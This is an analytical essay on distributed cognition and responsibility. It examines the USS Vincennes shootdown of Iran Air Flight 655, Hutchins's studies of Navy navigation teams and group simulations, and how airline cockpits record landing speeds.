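The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, tracked the same aircraft with less advanced equipment. Its crew saw the airliner climbing and read a Mode III code in the 6700s. Two of its operators recalled identifying it as a regular Iranian passenger flight and telling their tactical officer, who did not remember hearing this. The captain of the Sides judged the aircraft harmless and turned his attention elsewhere shortly before the Vincennes fired.

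Rochlin's (1990) argument in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes* centers on this comparison. He writes that in "precisely the same circumstances" the simpler ship provided the means for a correct identification and the more sophisticated one did not.

The Sides was in a somewhat different situation, however. It was not in a gunfight, and the airliner was going to pass it at a distance while heading almost straight for the Vincennes. It is also unclear whether the captain of the Sides decided that the aircraft was an airliner, although Rochlin supposes he did. The captain's reasons, as Fogarty lists them, included how close the aircraft would come to his ship, the lack of radar emissions and an F-14's limited ability to attack ships. These are reasons to think that even an F-14 would pose little danger. The comparison shows that a crew could read the altitude and the civilian code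 correctly that morning, but it is weaker evidence that Aegis caused the Vincennes's crew to get them wrong.

Taking both ships as the unit of analysis reveals a different failure. The ships were exchanging tracks automatically, and the Sides had come under Rogers's tactical control about four minutes before he fired. Yet Fogarty's timeline contains no message telling the Vincennes that people on the Sides thought the aircraft was a passenger flight. The data link carried positions and altitudes, so someone would have had to pass on the doubt by voice.

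### Preconceptions and stress

Fogarty called in a navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the formal hearings had closed, because the witnesses' recollections did not match the recordings. Drawing on their advice, he concluded that the information coordinator had distorted the data in "an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". This is called scenario fulfilment. Once the coordinator was sure that he was watching an F-14 that ignored warnings, he expected it to descend. This resembles confirmation bias, which Hutchins attributed to whole navigation teams.

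Scenario fulfilment fits the order of events, since the F-14 label came well before the reports of a descent. But the theory would fit almost any error that overstated a threat, and nobody could test it on the coordinator afterwards. Ding, a political scientist, writes in *Machine Failing* that later researchers have preferred to blame information overload and unwieldy displays.

If the distortion was unconscious, it would be harsh to blame the coordinator for it. His superiors are in a different position, because experienced officers know that excited people misreport things, which is one reason for having someone check. Rogers had weakened that check when he reorganised the combat information centre before reaching the Gulf. He made his best air-defence officer his personal adviser and gave the regular coordinator's job to someone with less experience. The adviser also had to talk to headquarters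 by radio, and Fogarty found that this reduced his ability to assess the aircraft independently. Crist thought that the change was sound when Rogers made it and that Rogers could not reasonably have foreseen this result.

Five psychologists testified to the House Armed Services Committee later that year. According to Rochlin, they discussed decisions under stress and complained that the government had supported too little research on the subject. They also objected to treating "operator error" as a sufficient explanation for disasters involving such complex technology. Ding quotes one of them, Richard Pew, as saying that designers decide what to automate when they settle a system's basic architecture, so they also need to analyse at that stage how the operators will perform.

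Rochlin accepts that stress contributed but doesn't consider it an excuse, because stress and confusion are normal in battle. He argues that if a warship's crew and equipment can't work properly under those conditions, the ship has failed as a weapons system, however well its radar performs.

### Displays and the people who ordered them

Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, attributes the shootdown to a badly designed interface. The consoles did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, or in which direction. Operators had to compare readings taken at different times and work out the trend, as the journalist Eric Lerner put it, "in their heads, on scratch pads, or on a calculator". Cummings wrongly states that the airliner was climbing away from the ship. It was climbing but getting closer, which gave the crew a real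 reason for concern.

Ding traces the missing indicator to the 1970s. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had used similar systems in the Vietnam War and wanted the display to show the rate of change. His managers answered that space was limited, that more information might overload operators, and that the width of the radar beam could make the figure unreliable. One of them added that the Navy had never asked for it. Jaffe told Ding that RCA sent its software requirements to the Navy for review and then held a single meeting about them, which lasted a few hours.

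This was a "waterfall" process, in which each stage finishes before the next begins and users try the product only near the end, when fundamental changes are expensive. Ding argues that such a process produces confusing displays and leaves known hazards in place. Jaffe gave his account decades later, so it warrants some caution. Better evidence about the testing comes from the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, whose staff finished their interviews four months before the shootdown. They found that crews in Aegis trials could often predict roughly when and from where the next mock attack would come.

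Fogarty's recordings suggest that the equipment was hard to use in a hurry. As the airliner approached, the air-defence coordinator kept pressing "engage" when the computer was prompting him to select a weapon. Another operator pressed a button more than twenty times without effect because the coordinator had not completed the authorisation.

A trend indicator would probably have helped, and Crowe recommended adding "ascending" or "descending" to the large screens. It is less certain that an indicator on the consoles would have saved the airliner. The coordinator had reported about 11,000 feet at 15 miles, so anyone who remembered that figure and then saw 12,000 would have known that the aircraft was not descending. The adviser did not make that comparison, and an arrow beside the number would not have helped him if he wasn't looking at it.

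Ding's explanation extends responsibility to people who were nowhere near the Gulf. If Jaffe warned his managers about a specific hazard, they can't say that nobody could have foreseen it. But they had reasons for their decision, and a mistaken choice between crowded and sparse displays is not necessarily negligent. Ding points out that the official report refers to Rogers more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

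### Control, management and the captain's choices

Rochlin thinks the problem lay in what the ship's organisation expected of people as well as in the displays. He distinguishes control from management. In control, decision makers trust their model to cover every situation, compare events with it and correct any deviation. In management, they accept that their model is incomplete and revise it as they go, like a goalkeeper watching an attack develop.

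Rochlin had studied American aircraft carriers during exercises, where one tactical officer combined information from many sources into a picture of the whole situation. On the Vincennes, he argues, the missile system had become central and the captain's main task was to decide whether to let it fire. The crew had neither the time nor the training to try out other explanations of what they were seeing.

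This would explain why a shouted "possible COMAIR" changed nothing, since nobody had the job of following up that possibility. The explanation is hard to test, because Rochlin compares one ship in combat with carriers on exercise and a frigate that was not under attack. Fogarty's evidence also partly counts against Rochlin. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the information from his computers. In the last minute the crew made too little use of their computers' data, which is not quite the same as relying on the computers too much.

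Rochlin answers that "Aegis worked" is the most misleading statement of all. He suggests that the events might never have happened without Aegis, and he compares praising the hardware to saying that the operation succeeded but the patient died. Judged as a joint cognitive system, the Vincennes failed, whether or not anyone on board was at fault.

Critics of Rogers point to his earlier actions. Ding cites David Evans, who argued in a naval journal in 1993 that Rogers's aggressive pursuit of the gunboats helped create the time pressure. Fogarty recorded that the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight. In Rogers's defence, the gunboats had fired on his helicopter, his superiors gave him permission to engage, and he testified that he was ready to break off until the boats turned towards him. He also let the aircraft come well inside the 20 miles at which he had said he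 would fire.

A captain who creates an emergency isn't fully excused by how little time it left him. This criticism holds only if the pursuit was unreasonable given what the captain knew before Flight 655 took off. Fogarty judged that the pursuit was within the rules.

### What a system-level explanation excuses

Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by any American involved. Crist had given one officer an administrative censure, but Crowe recommended against it and the Department of Defense withdrew it. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that nobody would face discipline, although the Navy would modify the displays and give operators psychological tests. When parts of the findings leaked, Time summarized them in the title of its article *Blaming Men Not Machines*, although the men received no formal blame either.

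Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran, for starting the fight and for letting an airliner fly into it. The control tower at Bandar Abbas did fail to warn the pilot. The pilot did not answer the radio warnings, but there is no evidence that he heard them or would have known they were meant for him. Fogarty found that the Navy's standard warnings did not make clear which aircraft they addressed. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1988), President Reagan attributed the accident ultimately to the war between Iran and Iraq. The war was certainly among the causes, but it does not by itself explain why the Vincennes fired, since those aboard the Sides were also in the Gulf that morning and decided to leave the aircraft alone.

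Rochlin complains that the inquiry treated culpability as the only issue. Under naval tradition a captain answers for everything that happens on his ship, so the investigators asked whether Rogers had acted reasonably on the information he received. They spent much less effort on why the information was so bad. Once they had cleared him and established that the equipment worked, they could only blame misfortune.

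People can still be responsible for an outcome that is explained by how their system worked. Each person's excuse depends on what that person could have known and done. Rogers has a fairly good excuse for believing the F-14 report, since he had other things to attend to and several people told him the same thing. His adviser's excuse for repeating the descent report is weaker, because he could have checked it against a display within reach. The wider explanation may also implicate people whom a narrow inquiry leaves out, such as the managers at RCA or whoever wrote the directive on labelling. This doesn't require holding the ship itself morally responsible.

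It is also unclear what the ship as a whole would have believed, since its computers recorded the correct altitude while its senior officers accepted a false one. A defender of system-level thinking could say that a system's belief is whatever guides its actions, in which case the Vincennes believed it was facing a descending fighter. But then the system's belief looks much like Captain Rogers's.

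The United States later paid US$61.8 million in compensation for the victims without admitting liability, according to The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents.

### The captain in the Chinese Room

Hew offers a more radical excuse for commanders. He starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room and receives cards with Chinese symbols on them. The man looks up the symbols in a rulebook and passes out the cards it specifies. His answers are correct, but he understands none of them. Searle used the thought experiment to argue against the idea that a computer could have a mind just by running the right program.

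Hew puts a commander in Searle's Chinese room. If a command system makes him handle symbols without regard to their meaning, he is not functioning as a moral agent, because moral agency requires at least a mind. Hew adds a second condition that doesn't come directly from Searle. A commander who works from symbols must have a way to check that they are true, including whether the sensors are working and whether people are using the sensors properly. A commander who can check but doesn't has chosen to be ignorant and remains accountable.

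Hew first suspected that the Vincennes had made Rogers process information without understanding it. He dropped this idea because it was nearly impossible to diagnose, and looked instead at how information passed between people and machines. Its meaning was lost along the way in two cases. A display showed the Mode II code with the airliner's track, although the two probably came from different aircraft. When Rogers asked about 4474, he meant the aircraft coming towards him, but somebody apparently answered by looking up the number.

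This describes the errors well but does little to show that Rogers lost his moral agency. Unlike the man in the room, he understood what he was told. He knew what an F-14 was and what a missile would do to it, and he held his fire for a time because of what a mistake would mean. Some of the reports he received were false, which is an ordinary reason to excuse someone and leaves his agency intact.

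The second condition is more relevant to Rogers. He could have checked the altitude, or told someone to, though he had only seconds to do it. He had no quick way to find out that the Mode II code had come from somewhere else. Applied strictly, however, the condition would deny moral agency to almost anyone in charge of a large organisation, since they all act on reports they can't verify in time. Hew leaves open who would be responsible if a commander were not. He mentions the people who designed, authorised and built the system, but says there is no established way to divide responsibility among them.

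Cummings worries that interfaces can act as a "moral buffer", making people feel less responsible than they are. The buffer works partly through distance. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, an authority told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. By Cummings's account, 70 per cent refused when they could see the victim, but only 35 per cent when they could not. She suggests that people may also treat the computer as an agent and shift some of the blame onto it. In one small study, computer science students held computers at least partly responsible for errors.

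Rogers and his adviser explained their decisions by their trust in colleagues, and neither claimed that the computer had decided. The Vincennes is therefore not a clear case of a computer acting as a buffer against feeling responsible. If there was a buffer, it consisted mostly of people. Cummings allows for that possibility, citing research that shows individuals feel less responsible for a task when they share it with a group.

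Her concern also applies to inquiries. She describes an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people who had to justify their performance on a flight simulator made fewer errors caused by trusting automation too readily. If that carries over to warships, the next crew could be less careful if officers take a system-level explanation as excusing everyone. To prevent this, inquiries would keep asking individuals for their reasons, while also asking whether the system gave them a fair chance to do better.

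Nobody can now fully reconstruct what the Vincennes crew saw and did at their consoles. Aegis preserved the button presses of many operators, but investigators could not extract the data from the consoles of Rogers, his air-defence adviser or the tactical officer. Crist wrote that the adviser could have seen that the aircraft was climbing by glancing at the display in front of him. The tapes do not show whether the adviser had selected the airliner's track, which would have displayed its altitude.

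## Hutchins's study of ship navigation, 1980 to 1995

Hutchins could record a crew at work on the bridge himself, whereas the investigators of Flight 655 had to reconstruct a crew's work from what the ship's computers had saved. His first chance came in November 1980, on a US Navy ship whose steam engineers he was studying. After most of a week below the waterline, he spent the last hours of the voyage into Seattle on the navigation bridge. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) says he wanted fresh air, and his professional excuse was to see where the engineers' orders came from. He logged 61 engine and helm commands in 75 minutes, but the navigators interested him more.

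Hutchins began studying navigators in earnest in the summer of 1984. By then he was a civilian psychologist at a Navy research centre in San Diego, free to choose his own project, and he knew the work from navigating racing yachts. He originally meant to study how individuals think outside the laboratory, but after his first period at sea he saw how much it mattered that the team shared the thinking, and he took the whole team as his unit of analysis.

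Hutchins's method, cognitive ethnography, adapts the anthropologist's practice of spending time among people to describe what they do. A cognitive ethnographer describes the mental tasks in a setting and how people do them, including the tools they use and the colleagues they talk to. Seifert and Hutchins report in *Learning from Error* that they watched teams on several ships during real operations and made recordings on three of the ships, with video on one. Hutchins transcribed what people said and gave the ship and the sailors false names.

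Hutchins had a theoretical reason for leaving the laboratory. Blomberg explains that Hutchins thought cognitive scientists had mistaken abilities of people with tools and colleagues for abilities of individual minds. For instance, someone who can multiply two six-digit numbers on paper may be unable to do it without the paper. A psychologist who overlooks the paper will look for a mental mechanism that doesn't exist.

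The method requires an observer who understands the work. Button (1997), in *Book Review*, doubts that anyone who couldn't navigate could have produced descriptions as deep as Hutchins's. Some informal evidence also supports Hutchins's account of the practice. One contributor to *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a discussion on the mariners' forum gCaptain, writes that an earlier article by Hutchins matches what they saw on Navy bridges from 1972 to 1987. They add that the article leaves out a second team, which simultaneously plotted the ship's position by radar for comparison and as a backup.

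### The fix cycle

Hutchins calls his main ship the USS Palau, a helicopter carrier that he followed into San Diego harbour. One person can navigate on the open sea, but near land the crew needs to know the ship's position every few minutes, which is too much work for one person. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe a team of up to ten that usually repeats the same cycle every three minutes.

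The cycle uses simple geometry. If a lighthouse lies in the direction 060 degrees from the ship, the ship must be somewhere on the line that runs from the lighthouse in the direction 240 degrees. Navigators call this a line of position. The ship's position on the chart is the point where two such lines cross.

| Step | Who does it | Representation | Transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sighting | A bearing taker on each side of the ship | A hairline over a compass scale, seen through a telescopic sight called an alidade | The direction of a landmark becomes a three-digit number |
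| Reporting | The bearing taker | Spoken digits on a telephone circuit | A reading on a scale becomes speech |
| Logging | The recorder | Written digits in the bearing log | Speech becomes a written record, which the recorder also reads aloud |
| Plotting | The plotter, at the chart | A pencil line | The number becomes an angle on a protractor, then a line through the landmark |
| Fixing | The plotter | A small triangle where three lines cross | Three lines become one position |
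| Projecting | The plotter | A point further along the ship's course | Two positions give a speed, and the speed gives the next expected position |

Hutchins, as quoted by Blomberg, calls each step "a trivial task for the person who performs it". The bearing taker has to recognise a landmark, line up the sight and read a scale at the right moment. The bearing takers read their scales on a signal because the ship is moving. At 15 knots it covers about 77 metres in ten seconds, so two bearings taken ten seconds apart would be from two different places.

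Projecting the next position depends on the ship's speed, and navigators have a quick way of finding it. Hutchins (2010), in *Enaction, Imagination, and Insight*, describes the three-minute rule. A nautical mile is very nearly 2,000 yards, and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour. A ship that travels 100 yards in three minutes is therefore covering about one nautical mile an hour, which is one knot. If it travels 1,500 yards between two fixes, its speed is 15 knots. The plotter spans the distance on the chart with a pair of dividers, moves them to the scale, reads "1500" and ignores the last two zeros. (The exact answer is 14.8, because a nautical mile is about 2,025 yards, but the difference hardly matters here.)

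Hutchins says that nearly all navigators can use this rule but few know why it works. Someone worked it out long ago, and the plotter now benefits by looking at a label. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation* summarises a 1990 chapter in which Hutchins argues that such tools replace a hard task with an easier one, in this case division with reading a scale, rather than amplifying a person's abilities.

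The plotter uses the speed to mark where the ship should be in another three minutes. For the next fix, someone must then choose three landmarks whose bearing lines will cross at steep angles there. The bearing takers find those landmarks, and the cycle starts again.

Hutchins compared Navy navigation with traditional navigation in Micronesia, where navigators cross open ocean without charts or instruments. They judge their progress by how the direction of an island off to one side shifts against the points where stars rise and set. Where there is no convenient island, they imagine one. Hutchins argues that a single description covers what navigators in both traditions compute, though they represent and carry out the computation very differently. The comparison supports his view that a society with better instruments need not have better minds, and it shows that much of what a Navy plotter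 appears to know is in the chart.

### A bearing two degrees out

Suppose the ship's crew takes bearings on three landmarks, which lie at 000, 060 and 120 degrees. The first is 3 nautical miles (5,556 metres) away, and its bearing is wrong by 2 degrees. The pencil line on the chart still passes through the landmark, but it misses the ship's true position by 5,556 × sin 2°, or about 194 metres. In a harbour channel, that error could put the ship on the wrong side of a buoy.

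If the plotter drew only the first two lines, they would cross roughly 220 metres from the ship, and nothing on the chart would look wrong. The third line reveals the error because it misses that crossing, so the three lines form a triangle with sides of roughly 220 metres. A plotter who sees the triangle knows there is an error, but not which line is wrong. Taking the middle of the triangle as the position would still leave an error of about 130 metres, because the ship in this example is at one of the corners.

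Navigators want the two lines to cross at a steep angle because, at only 10 degrees, the same 2-degree error would move the crossing by about a kilometre.

Seifert and Hutchins found surprisingly high rates of error in the teams they observed, but team members caught and corrected virtually all of the errors, so the finished positions gave little sign of them. The triangle was one reason they caught so many. Another was that the plotter thinks about a bearing differently from the person who reads it. A bearing taker often treats the reading as a string of three digits and may not notice that it points the wrong way. The plotter has to turn the digits back into a direction, which makes an absurd reading easier to spot.

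The teams also benefited from how the Navy trains navigators. Sailors start by gathering bearings and later move on to processing them, which is the same order in which information moves through the team. The person who receives a faulty bearing has therefore usually done the job that produced it, and can guess what went wrong. Seifert and Hutchins think nobody arranged the training this way to catch errors.

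Seifert and Hutchins give an example of how precisely a colleague can guess the source of an error. At noon, with the ship directly west of its harbour, someone asked a novice how much further west they could go and still be back by four o'clock. The novice measured how far the ship travels in an hour and marked off four of those lengths from the harbour. An experienced colleague saw at once that if the ship went that far, it would not be back in time. If the harbour was an hour away, for example, the ship had three hours to spare and should turn round after half of them, at half past one. Seifert and Hutchins suggest that the novice had started solving a more familiar problem, how far the ship is from a given place, and a colleague who sees that knows what to explain.

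This checking takes spare attention. Seifert and Hutchins point out that a heavy workload can cause more errors and leave people less time to notice one another's. On some ships an experienced navigator does none of the calculations and only watches for mistakes. Giving that person calculations to do might prevent some errors, but the team would then catch fewer of those that remained. On the Vincennes, the officer whose job included checking aircraft reports was also talking to headquarters by radio.

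These findings are good evidence that the team processes information as a system, because they explain why the positions it plotted were more reliable than its individual members. Based on the findings, Seifert and Hutchins suggested showing bearing takers the full circle of directions instead of the small part of the scale they normally saw, so that they would notice an implausible bearing sooner.

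### Losing the gyrocompass

The alidade gives true bearings only while the ship has a working gyrocompass, an instrument that uses a spinning wheel to find true north. Hutchins was on the bridge with a video camera when an engineering breakdown disabled the gyrocompass just as the ship was entering a narrow channel.

The bearing takers could now measure only relative bearings, which are angles from the ship's bow. To get a true bearing, someone had to add the ship's heading from the old magnetic compass, along with two corrections. Variation is the difference between magnetic north and true north in that part of the world. Deviation is the error caused by the magnetic surroundings of the compass on that particular ship. It changes with the ship's heading, and sailors look it up on a card posted near the compass. Hutchins gives the full sum as:

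TB = C + D + V + RB

True bearing equals compass heading plus deviation plus variation plus relative bearing. In a made-up example, a heading of 225 degrees, a deviation of 3, a variation of 14 and a relative bearing of 241 add up to 483. Subtracting a full circle of 360 leaves a true bearing of 123 degrees.

The crew had to do this for every landmark while the ship kept moving. In the book, Hutchins follows the calculations line by line. At first the plotter and the recorder added the numbers in whatever order they became available. The plotter did the sums in his head for about a dozen lines, fell behind and fetched a calculator. Around the sixteenth line he gave the calculator to the recorder and told him what to add. Hutchins found that the calculator made the pair neither faster nor more accurate, but it changed how they divided the work.

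After thirty-odd lines the two men settled into a better order. The ship's heading and its corrections are the same for all three landmarks in a fix, so adding them once and reusing the sum takes five additions per fix instead of nine. At about the forty-second line they began calling this sum the "total". The name made it easy for one man to work out the sum and the other to use it.

Nobody had designed this sensible division of labour. In *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, Hutchins (1991) says that some of the team's response came from conscious reflection, but that the division of labour arose as each man adjusted to what seemed required of him at the time. He concludes that the organisation discovered the solution before any of the participants did.

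The recordings support the claim that nobody proposed the new arrangement in advance and that it emerged from many small adjustments. To say that the crew as a whole discovered it is a stronger claim. People who cut across a lawn wear a path into it, and the path may be shorter than the one the gardener planned, but few would say that the walkers as a group discovered it. One could answer that the crew, unlike the walkers, went on to use the arrangement deliberately and named part of it, but by then the individual participants had discovered it too.

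### The missing correction

For the first 38 lines, the crew left deviation out of the sum. The triangles on the chart grew, and the plotter complained that they were "monstrous" and said he was trying to work out which line was off.

All three bearings were off. On the ship's southwesterly heading the deviation was 3 degrees, so every bearing came out 3 degrees too small. If three landmarks were evenly spaced around the ship, each one nautical mile away, each line would miss the ship by about 97 metres, and together the lines would form a triangle with sides of about 340 metres. Correcting any one line would still leave a triangle. The plotter's checks on individual lines failed because he was looking for one bad bearing when the fault was in the formula. If the ship and the three landmarks lie on one circle, the triangle test can't detect a shared error, because the three wrong lines still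 meet at a single point away from the ship's true position.

Hutchins uses the video to describe how the plotter found the answer. The plotter laid his protractor on the chart and swung it slightly clockwise from one of the lines, which would have made the triangle smaller, then did the same with a second line. He said the third bearing aloud, "one two zero", picked up the protractor and began to set it. Then he drew a sharp breath, stopped and looked up. He went to the deviation card, came back and said, "add three to everything". Adding 3 degrees to each bearing made the triangle smaller.

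In his book, Hutchins left the plotter's hand movements out of this story, and he later conceded that his account failed to explain the discovery. His newer explanation is that the plotter still had the feel of those small clockwise turns when he looked at the scale, where clockwise means larger numbers, and that this combination gave him the idea of adding a little to the bearing. Parts of this are speculative, as Hutchins says, because the video shows what the plotter did with the protractor but not what he felt. The plotter may simply have suddenly remembered a term that every navigator learns. Hutchins accepts both "remembered" and "noticed" as fair descriptions of what happened.

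The episode therefore contains two kinds of achievement. The division of labour belongs to the pair, since neither man planned it or could have carried it out alone. But it was the plotter who remembered the missing term, while looking at one triangle. The chart and the card helped him a great deal, but according to Hutchins in *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, the final step, from "these bearings are all slightly too small" to "we have left out deviation", depends on processes that the recordings do not reveal. The crucial part of the insight seems to have happened in the plotter's head, which is a problem for anyone who wants to attribute the insight to the team.

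### Simulated groups

Hutchins also wanted to know how patterns of communication affect what a group comes to believe. Because a working bridge is a poor place for such experiments, he ran computer simulations of what he calls "communities of connectionist networks". A connectionist network is a program made of simple units that strengthen or weaken one another's activity.

Each network represented one member of a group, and each unit represented a hypothesis about some part of the situation. Hypotheses that fit together strengthened each other, and hypotheses that conflicted weakened each other, until the network settled on one consistent interpretation and suppressed the alternative. In the case of the aircraft that approached the Vincennes (not Hutchins's example), "fighter", "descending" and "hostile" fit together, as do "airliner", "climbing" and "harmless". A network that initially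 favours "fighter" will tend to suppress "climbing" even when some of the evidence supports it, which is confirmation bias in a single member.

Members communicated through links between their networks, so one member's confidence in a hypothesis could raise or lower another's. Hutchins could vary each member's starting leanings and evidence. He could also vary who was linked to whom, how persuasive the members were, which hypotheses they exchanged and when they began to communicate.

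Members who never communicated often ended up with different interpretations, while those who communicated strongly from the start soon agreed, usually on whatever most of them had first been inclined to believe. Contrary evidence then made little difference, and the group could show more confirmation bias than its members would have alone.

A toy calculation, much simpler than the simulations, shows how this can happen. Six operators each lean towards "fighter" with a strength of 0.1. New evidence then pushes each of them towards "airliner", the correct answer, with a strength of 0.3. An operator working alone ends up leaning 0.2 towards "airliner". But if each operator also adds the other five's initial leanings at full strength, that contributes another 0.5 towards "fighter", and everyone ends up 0.3 on the wrong side. If they gave their colleagues' views only a fifth of that weight, they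 would all get it right. The error arises because each operator treats five colleagues as five extra pieces of evidence, when all of them are repeating the same initial hunch.

The timing of communication matters for the same reason. If members each form a view from their own evidence before discussing it, the group may discover that the evidence conflicts. But it then needs a way to settle the disagreement, such as a vote or a person in charge, and that may be too slow for a crew with seven minutes.

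A simulation like this shows that something can happen, but not how often it does. Real people can ask a colleague "how do you know?", and the answer may reveal that three reports go back to one reading. Hutchins's networks exchanged degrees of confidence but not reasons, which makes them easier to mislead than a careful crew, though they may be a fair model of a hurried one. On the Vincennes, several people heard "F-14" and repeated it, and a 24-character tag had no room for the reasons.

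Hutchins concludes that groups must have cognitive properties that no one could predict from the properties of their members. The simulations support this if "properties of their members" leaves out how the members are connected. Two groups of identical networks can reach different conclusions depending on which networks communicate with each other, and when. But the computer could predict each group's conclusion from the members and the links together. The claim is really that organisation matters, which is true and useful, and a sceptic about group minds can accept it. It does not settle whether a group with a confirmation bias is an agent with beliefs, which philosophers later disputed.

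### What navigation leaves out

Button, a sociologist at Xerox's research centre in Cambridge, admired the fieldwork but questioned the theory. He argued that removing the book's cognitive vocabulary would take nothing away from its account of what the navigators do. Sociologists had spent decades explaining how people coordinate their work, and he saw no evidence that calling a team's social organisation its "computational architecture" explained it any better.

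Button is partly right, since one can describe the telephone, the log and the pencil line without calling any of them cognitive. But the vocabulary of representations is useful because it directs attention to what happens to a bearing between the alidade and the chart, and so to the point where a bearing taker's digits lose their connection with a direction. Seifert and Hutchins based a practical suggestion on this. Their suggestion requires only the claim that the team processes information, and Button's objection has more force against the further claim that the team thinks.

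Readers also disagreed about how much cognition the book places inside people's heads. In the same symposium, the sociologist Bruno Latour took its central lesson to be that cognition has nothing to do with minds or individuals. Charles Bazerman read it more cautiously, as showing that people do have representations in their heads, but for narrower tasks than the difficulty of navigation as a whole would suggest. Bazerman's reading fits the evidence better, because the gyrocompass episode depended heavily on what one plotter knew.

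A ship's bridge is also an unusually favourable place to find a group that works like a computer. The procedures are centuries old, the Navy has written them down, and everyone aboard wants to avoid running aground. Blomberg cites Victor Kaptelinin and Bonnie Nardi, who study how people use computers and observe that distributed cognition suits highly structured systems with an overall goal, because without such a goal it is hard to describe people's activity as problem solving. The bearing takers on the Palau had nothing to gain by passing on a misleading number, as someone might in a company where two departments are competing for the same budget.

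Military discipline only partly explains the shared purpose. Bazerman points out that crews of merchant ships and yachts navigate in similar teams, and that most organised work requires people to take on roles that others have defined. He thinks the book raises the question of why people commit to such roles when they may be tired, bored or annoyed with one another. Tracing representations from one medium to the next does little to answer that question. It matters for responsibility, because a misread bearing looks the same in the log whether the person made an honest effort or couldn't be bothered.

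Critics had complained that the book contains very little about the people in it, and Hutchins agreed that it offers almost nothing on what the navigators did as "flesh-and-blood people". He found it odd that a theory about people interacting with things included so little about bodies. With a grant from the Santa Fe Institute, he digitised the old videos and went through them again. In *Robust Embodied Navigation*, he hypothesises that the team coped with disruption partly because of how its members used their bodies.

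The videos showed navigators representing a line of position in several ways before anyone drew it. They might look at the chart and imagine the line, or sketch it with a finger in the air about half a metre above the paper. They also traced it on the surface, or laid the protractor roughly in place and moved it about to see what would happen. Only the last step, drawing the pencil line, is part of the official procedure. The navigators used the others to try out a fix before committing to it, as the plotter was doing when he found the missing 3 degrees.

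These gestures make it harder to say where one person's thinking stops. A colleague can see and object to a line traced over the chart with a finger, but not one that someone only imagines. But each gesture is also made by a particular person with particular training, so the closer analysis returned attention to individuals, whom the theory had at first overlooked. Hutchins had meanwhile moved his fieldwork to airline cockpits, where he studied how two pilots and a set of cards together remember a landing speed.

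## Memory and automation in the airline cockpit, 1992 to 2006

An airliner's wing is shaped for cruising and can't produce enough lift to hold the aircraft up at landing speeds. So as the aircraft slows, the crew extend slats from the front edge of the wing and flaps from the back, which enlarge the wing and increase its lift. At each slat and flap setting, the wing stalls below a certain speed: it abruptly loses lift and the aircraft drops. Crews stay above a minimum manoeuvring speed for each setting, which leaves a margin over the stall. They can't extend the slats and flaps fully too early, because fast air strains the flaps, and airline manuals tell pilots to wait until the aircraft is close to the minimum speed.

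These speeds also depend on weight. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the slowest safe speed rises with the square root of the weight:

v₂ = v₁ × √(W₂ / W₁)

By this formula, an aircraft that can land at 128 knots at 122,000 pounds could land at about 117 knots at 102,000 pounds. A crew that mistakenly used the speed for the lower weight when flying at the higher one would approach the runway about 11 knots too slowly.

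### From a weight to four markers

Hutchins, in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, follows these numbers through the cockpit of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet with two pilots. One pilot flies, and the other talks to air traffic control, reads the checklists and operates the aircraft's systems. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while there is little else to do, the pilot who is not flying reads the aircraft's weight from the fuel panel. In Hutchins's example it is 121,600 pounds. A booklet in the cockpit usually has a card for every 2,000 pounds, so the pilot opens it at 122,000. (The difference of 400 pounds changes the landing speed by about a fifth of a knot.)

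The card lists eight speeds, and the pilots mark four of them:

| Speed in knots | What it is |
|---|---|
| 227 | Minimum manoeuvring speed with slats and flaps retracted |
| 177 | Minimum with slats extended but no flaps |
| 152 | Minimum with slats extended and flaps at 15 degrees |
| 128 | Landing speed with slats extended and flaps at 40 degrees |

The pilot who looked up the card reads the speeds aloud, and the other repeats them. Each pilot slides four small pointers, called speed bugs, around the rim of their own airspeed dial to mark those speeds. The card stays visible a few inches below the weight display, so either pilot can check later that it is the right card.

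As the aircraft slows, the needle on the dial moves towards the bug at 227. The pilot flying calls for the next setting, and the other pilot should check that the speed is suitable before moving the lever. Hutchins suspects that airlines divided the job this way so that the pilot flying could keep both hands on the controls, but this division also means that two people look at the speed. On the final approach, both pilots compare their bugs with each other's and with the card.

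A fifth pointer inside the dial, the orange "salmon bug", shows the target speed. Its base is about ten knots wide, so if the needle points to any part of it, the pilot can see that the aircraft is within five knots of the target. A Boeing engineer told Hutchins that the specification for a similar dial doesn't state this width. The engineers had designed the base to be easy to find without hiding more than one large mark on the scale, and pilots discovered for themselves that they could use it to check the five-knot range.

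At 500 feet, the pilot who is not flying calls out the height, the speed relative to the target ("plus four" means four knots fast) and the rate of descent. The pilot flying can then hear the speed without looking away from the approach.

### What "the cockpit remembers" adds

Hutchins rejects the usual description of a speed bug as a memory aid, because the bug does nothing to improve a pilot's memory. Once it is in place, nobody has to recall the number 227. Instead, the pilot judges by position when the needle is nearing a bug, and only has to know which setting goes with it. Hutchins calls the whole process the cockpit's memory because the crew create a representational state, keep it, and use it ten or fifteen minutes later to organise what they do.

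This description draws attention to what a study of the pilots' memories would miss, such as how long each copy of a number lasts and who can see it. A spoken speed is lost at once unless someone is listening, while the bug stays in place however often air traffic control interrupts. The description also helps to show which errors the crew can catch. Comparing the copies will reveal a misheard number or a misplaced bug. But if the weight on the fuel panel were wrong, the card, the callouts and all the bugs would give the same wrong speeds, much as the Palau's three bearings all lacked the same correction.

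The pilots still have to remember what each bug means, and they may well remember some of the speeds too. Hutchins accepts that he has no evidence of how long such memories last or how good they are. A sceptic could say that the pilots write something down and look it up later, as anyone does with a diary, which Hutchins's definition of memory is broad enough to cover. His analysis shows in detail that the cockpit stores and retrieves information, but it would take more to show that the cockpit remembers in the sense that a pilot does.

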